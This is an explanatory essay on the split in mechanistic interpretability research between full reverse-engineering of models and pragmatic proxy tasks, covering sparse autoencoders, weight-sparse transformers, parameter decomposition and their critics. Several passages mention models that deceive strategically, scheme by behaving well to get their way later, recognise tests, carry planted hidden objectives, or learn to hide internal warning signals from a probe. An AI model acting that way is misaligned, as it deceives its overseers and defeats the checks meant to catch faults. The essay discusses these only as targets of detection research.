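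The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit. Researchers explore an interesting setting for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that shows their findings matter. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once before dropping the project. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, has succeeded with looser rules. Lindsey's team explores freely until it understands a behaviour, and uses measurable tasks mostly as a final check.

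The danger is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong that broadly endorses the change of course, treats this as the framework's main risk. The team's answer is to keep checking whether the task still tracks the aim, which depends on the judgement of the same people who chose the task.

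### Why the team gave up full reverse-engineering

The team had adopted SAEs hoping they would give a readable version of any activation. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error made possible unless it reached zero. The researchers say they learned far more from tasks with a definite purpose, such as the experiment on detecting harmful requests, in which a linear probe generalised better than SAE classifiers.

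They list several other obstacles. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so the error contains real features as well as noise. Models also show *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, so the experiment is misleading about what the removed part did. The behaviour that now matters most for safety comes from large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, and most existing techniques struggle with these models.

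Nanda and colleagues base this on their view that a network has some legible structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to its performance. Their successes have all come from the legible part. They are willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on how much it can matter, and to accept that their understanding will stay incomplete.

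None of this proves that the goal is out of reach. Larger dictionaries keep finding real concepts, which suggests that the work won't be finished soon, but one would also expect this if a long but finite list of concepts were slowly being completed. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot rule out success with more time, and they describe ambitious work as one bet among several. They recommend that the next researcher to enter the field work on proxy tasks, where they think that person will do more good. They answer the objection that they are just giving up with "Maybe?" and add that they feel good about their chances on the goal they care about, which is for AGI to go well. Robert Wiblin, introducing his interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

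### Gao's case for understanding

Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can add print statements and piece together a picture, which may be misleading, from the little that each one reveals. Or the programmer can use a debugger to see the program's whole state, and often discover at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a mechanistic understanding to be most useful where outward behaviour cannot separate two explanations, such as when a model may be scheming, or behaving well only to get its way later.

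He also wants knowledge that will outlast current models, since AGI will probably look very different from them. Someone who knows why a safety technique works can tell which changes might break it. Without that knowledge, using the technique is like fixing software by toggling settings until the error goes away. A commenter under his post adds that many pragmatic methods optimise against a warning signal inside the model, as Goodfire does with its probe, and so risk teaching the model to hide the signal. A developer who understood the cause of the warning could correct it directly.

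The debugger comparison describes what success would be like. A debugger reads the program's actual state, while the best current tools give an approximation with unknown gaps, so they share some of the faults of print statements. Gao's argument about future models depends less on the quality of today's tools, but it assumes that findings about small or old models carry over to new ones, which is also uncertain.

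Gao disagrees with the claim that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Researchers can replace a unit's real activations with the ones its written explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. They can also use *causal scrubbing*, which roughly means swapping in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and others can devise, so people use weaker tests. Gao takes the zeros as a sign that there is a lot of room for progress, though they could equally be a sign that the goal is far away. He wants the field to reward researchers for passing harder tests, even when the circuits they publish look no more impressive than earlier ones.

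The disagreement over measurement is smaller than it looks. Nanda and colleagues accept a correct and surprising prediction about a model as a proxy task, even if it has no obvious connection to safety. They reject reconstruction error as a measure of success.

A commenter under Gao's post makes the more basic objection that "full understanding" may not describe anything a person could have, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person only needs to be able to answer any one question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires understanding all of the detail. The commenter asks why the goal is still called ambitious if Gao settles for answers that are merely well supported. The commenter still supports most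 of the research, partly because it seems more likely than other work to apply to future systems. Gao himself writes that full understanding might not be possible.

### Transformers with few weights

OpenAI's main attempt at the ambitious goal is to train models that are easier to understand in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and little opportunity to mix several concepts.

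They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A *node* in these circuits is a single neuron or channel, and an *edge* is a single nonzero weight. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, so that it carried no information about the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

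One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including weights that the circuit does not use. A person could inspect all 41, but could not inspect every connection to a typical part of a dense model.

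Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. The model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. If a mark is worth 1, one bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two brackets give 0.2, so the model can tell a nested list from a flat one. But if a nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake it for a flat list. They found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Both camps ask for this kind of evidence, in which researchers derive a failure from a mechanism before they observe it.

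Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say they are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading models. With their method, it is hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although larger models did have a better trade-off between ability and readability. Interpreting each of the three simple circuits they examined by hand took a researcher about a day, and not all of the nodes had a single meaning.

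They suggest two ways to learn about dense models from sparse ones. The first is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. Gao imagines starting with a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The second is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. When the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

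Gao and colleagues also propose training a bridged model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal. They say this might not be enough to fully reverse-engineer a leading model, but could still support a case that a model is safe. This would put an ambitious tool to a pragmatic use, though it is so far only a proposal.

Later researchers have studied single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of an ordinary model, Pythia-70M. The many weights that are zero need no explanation, so a large share of all the weights is accounted for. However, one weight can still take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

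### Splitting up an existing model's weights

*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights of an ordinary trained model, whereas an SAE splits up its activations. Its advocates argue that the weights do the computing, so an account of the activations alone leaves out the algorithm. One advocate is Lee Sharkey, whose group published the early report on recovering artificial features with sparse autoencoders. He now works at Goodfire, where Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues produced the first full decomposition of a language model (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

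The method rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far an activation x points along v and writes that amount in the direction u. If x has no component along v, the term contributes nothing. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent computations in superposition. For each token, a second network estimates how necessary each term is. Training rewards decompositions in which few terms are necessary at a time, each term is as simple as possible, and the terms add up to the original weights.

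The most important requirement is that removing the unnecessary terms in *any* combination should leave the output unchanged. Suppose that one term adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would wrongly classify both as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the decomposition against an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

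They applied the method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used 9,972 terms, of which an average of 205 were necessary on any token. Most of the terms had coherent meanings, and some showed how several attention heads share one computation, which could not be explained with attribution graphs. As a demonstration, the researchers changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

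Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance the decomposition keeps by finding the point in the model's original training when it predicted text equally well. With every term switched on, the decomposition matches the model 82% of the way through training. With only the terms supposedly needed for each token, it matches the model between 8% and 12% of the way through. They note that an SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but warn that such comparisons between models are rough.

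The result is weakest under adversarial attack, and the safety argument depends on it holding there. The researchers measured how far an attack moved the model's predictions from the originals using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and about 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer attack. Parts labelled unnecessary can therefore still wreck the output when an adversary searches for longer.

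Separate runs also don't give fully consistent results. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that matching terms from two full decompositions with different random seeds had average cosine similarities of about 0.5. That is well above chance in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but far from finding the same parts twice. SAEs have the same problem.

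Since the full method takes a lot of computing power, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what a model uses on chosen inputs and put everything else into one large remainder. Recovering the parts of the four-layer model that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they targeted two lines of code that import the Python libraries numpy and pandas, which programmers abbreviate to "np" and "pd". Swapping the outputs of a few terms made the model write "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, with almost no effect on other text. The edit is impressive, but Vigouroux and Sharkey note that short memorised phrases are an easy target.

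In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled to a much larger model by splitting one matrix at a time and tying each term to an activation feature like those an SAE finds. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model could pick the odd one out of five text examples 62% of the time with their terms, but only 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with terms from Goodfire's method. They gained scale partly by dropping the test that Bushnaq and colleagues rely on most, which requires that unnecessary terms be removable in any combination. They dropped it because it had mixed or harmful effects on their results.

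| Work | Largest model | What the researchers decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues, April 2026 | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | All weights except the embeddings, on general text |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026 | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without the embeddings | Only the parts used on two lines of code |
| Cao and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen-3-8B, about 8 billion parameters | One weight matrix |

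Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as the only language model in the table with a full decomposition.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal between the two positions. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is less demanding than listing every feature, because a company could detect most problems without understanding most of the model. But to know whether it had met the goal, the company would need a count of the problems that exist, and nobody has one for a real model.

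With 2027 close, the published results are far from the target. In Anthropic's own test, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no training data usually missed a planted objective. Its audits have used interpretability to explain some faults in real models, such as replies in the wrong language, but explaining a fault after someone has noticed it is easier than detecting one. To show that Anthropic had met the target, auditors would need to find faults that arose naturally, and someone would have to check independently how many they had missed.

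### Critics of the field and of the change of course

Outsiders had doubted the programme long before Google DeepMind did. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which examined the field's proposed uses one by one. He argued against enumerative safety on the grounds that a feature is not dangerous in itself, since danger depends on how features combine. Elhage and colleagues had already made a similar point, but Segerie was more pessimistic about whether anyone could trace the combinations.

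Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in May 2025. They argued that large models are complex systems, like brains, and that researchers should study them from the top down, through broad patterns in their activations, rather than build up an explanation from tiny parts. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 gives this view some support, since finding a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts is roughly a top-down method. But the bottom-up approach has also produced a real finding, in the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

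Hendrycks also replied under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and said he had left interpretability out of an earlier research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because of his doubts. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*. The personal charge is hard to test, but his record shows that a sceptic could reach the team's conclusion without spending years on SAEs.

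*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues against the new policy. It says that methods for looking inside models are more complex and need more computation than the simpler methods they have to compete with. Researchers keep only the ones that beat those simpler methods on a chosen task, and over time they stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts that an activation does not contain and cannot show which part of the activation led to the description. The post argues that this tool therefore doesn't provide understanding of the model and may also fail as a safety tool.

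This argument has some merit, because a result about how networks store features could be true and important without improving benchmark results this year. The example is less convincing, since natural language autoencoders did raise the success rate of auditing agents. Nanda and colleagues also allow for tasks that measure understanding directly, such as finding a planted goal or predicting the effect of an edit. The strength of the selection effect depends on how often research teams choose tasks like those rather than ones where prompting can be the best method.

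### Arguments from byproducts

Defenders of the ambitious goal often point to the methods, trained researchers and unexpected findings the work has produced along the way. A commenter under Nanda's post, whom others in the thread call Richard, argues more generally that nobody can identify in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying, before they had invented their theories, to predict how those theories would change the world. He thinks planning for impact steers people away from such work.

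History is a poor test of this argument because we remember the people whose curiosity paid off and forget most of the others. The argument also supports open-ended research in general better than it supports full reverse-engineering, which was meant from the start to have impact by listing the features and then ruling out deception. Some of the best findings came from exploring with an unfinished tool. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, had expected Claude to choose its rhyme at the last moment, but found that it planned the rhyme ahead. Another commenter in the thread points out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger.

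Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce more of the biggest successes, and they want part of the field to do it. But they argue that researchers already prefer it, so the next person should do something else. This argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, and they admit it is hard to tell how many are really trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which is few enough that a shortage there is at least plausible.

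A second argument for staying ambitious is that an ambitious goal attracts people and money that a modest one would not. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Goodfire describes a very ambitious mission to its investors. But the whole AI industry also grew enormously in those years, so it is unclear how much of the field's growth the goal caused. The growth harmed safety if the new researchers would otherwise have worked on something more useful for it. It helped if they came from outside safety research, or if their skills carry over when they change direction. DeepMind's team, for example, now uses its experience with SAEs for other work on model internals.

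Whether the same effort would have achieved more elsewhere is the hardest of these questions, because nobody can rerun the years since 2020. Some evidence suggests it would have. On AuditBench, a black-box tool using varied prompts from a second model beat every tool that used the model's internals. That was ordinary engineering, and researchers could have done more of it sooner. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them. But linear probes already worked well with little effort, and it is not obvious that hundreds more people could have improved them much. More behavioural testing would also have been limited by models' ability to recognise tests, the problem that brought Anthropic's interpretability researchers into its audits. The case for a misallocation is therefore strongest against the last stretch of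 SAE research, after comparisons with simple baselines had become possible, and much weaker against the first experiments, when nobody knew how well the method would work.

Byproducts are also weak evidence that the original goal is achievable. Alchemists improved distillation while trying to make gold. A partial dictionary can suggest a hypothesis to an auditor whether or not a complete one is possible, so useful tools would probably have appeared in either case. Someone might give full reverse-engineering a 10% chance of being possible, and useful tools an 80% chance of having appeared by now if it is possible and a 60% chance if it isn't. Seeing the tools should then raise the 10% estimate only to about 13%, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54) ≈ 0.13. Progress on the goal itself would justify a larger change, for example a decomposition of even a small language model that held up when an adversary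 searched for 160 steps instead of 20.
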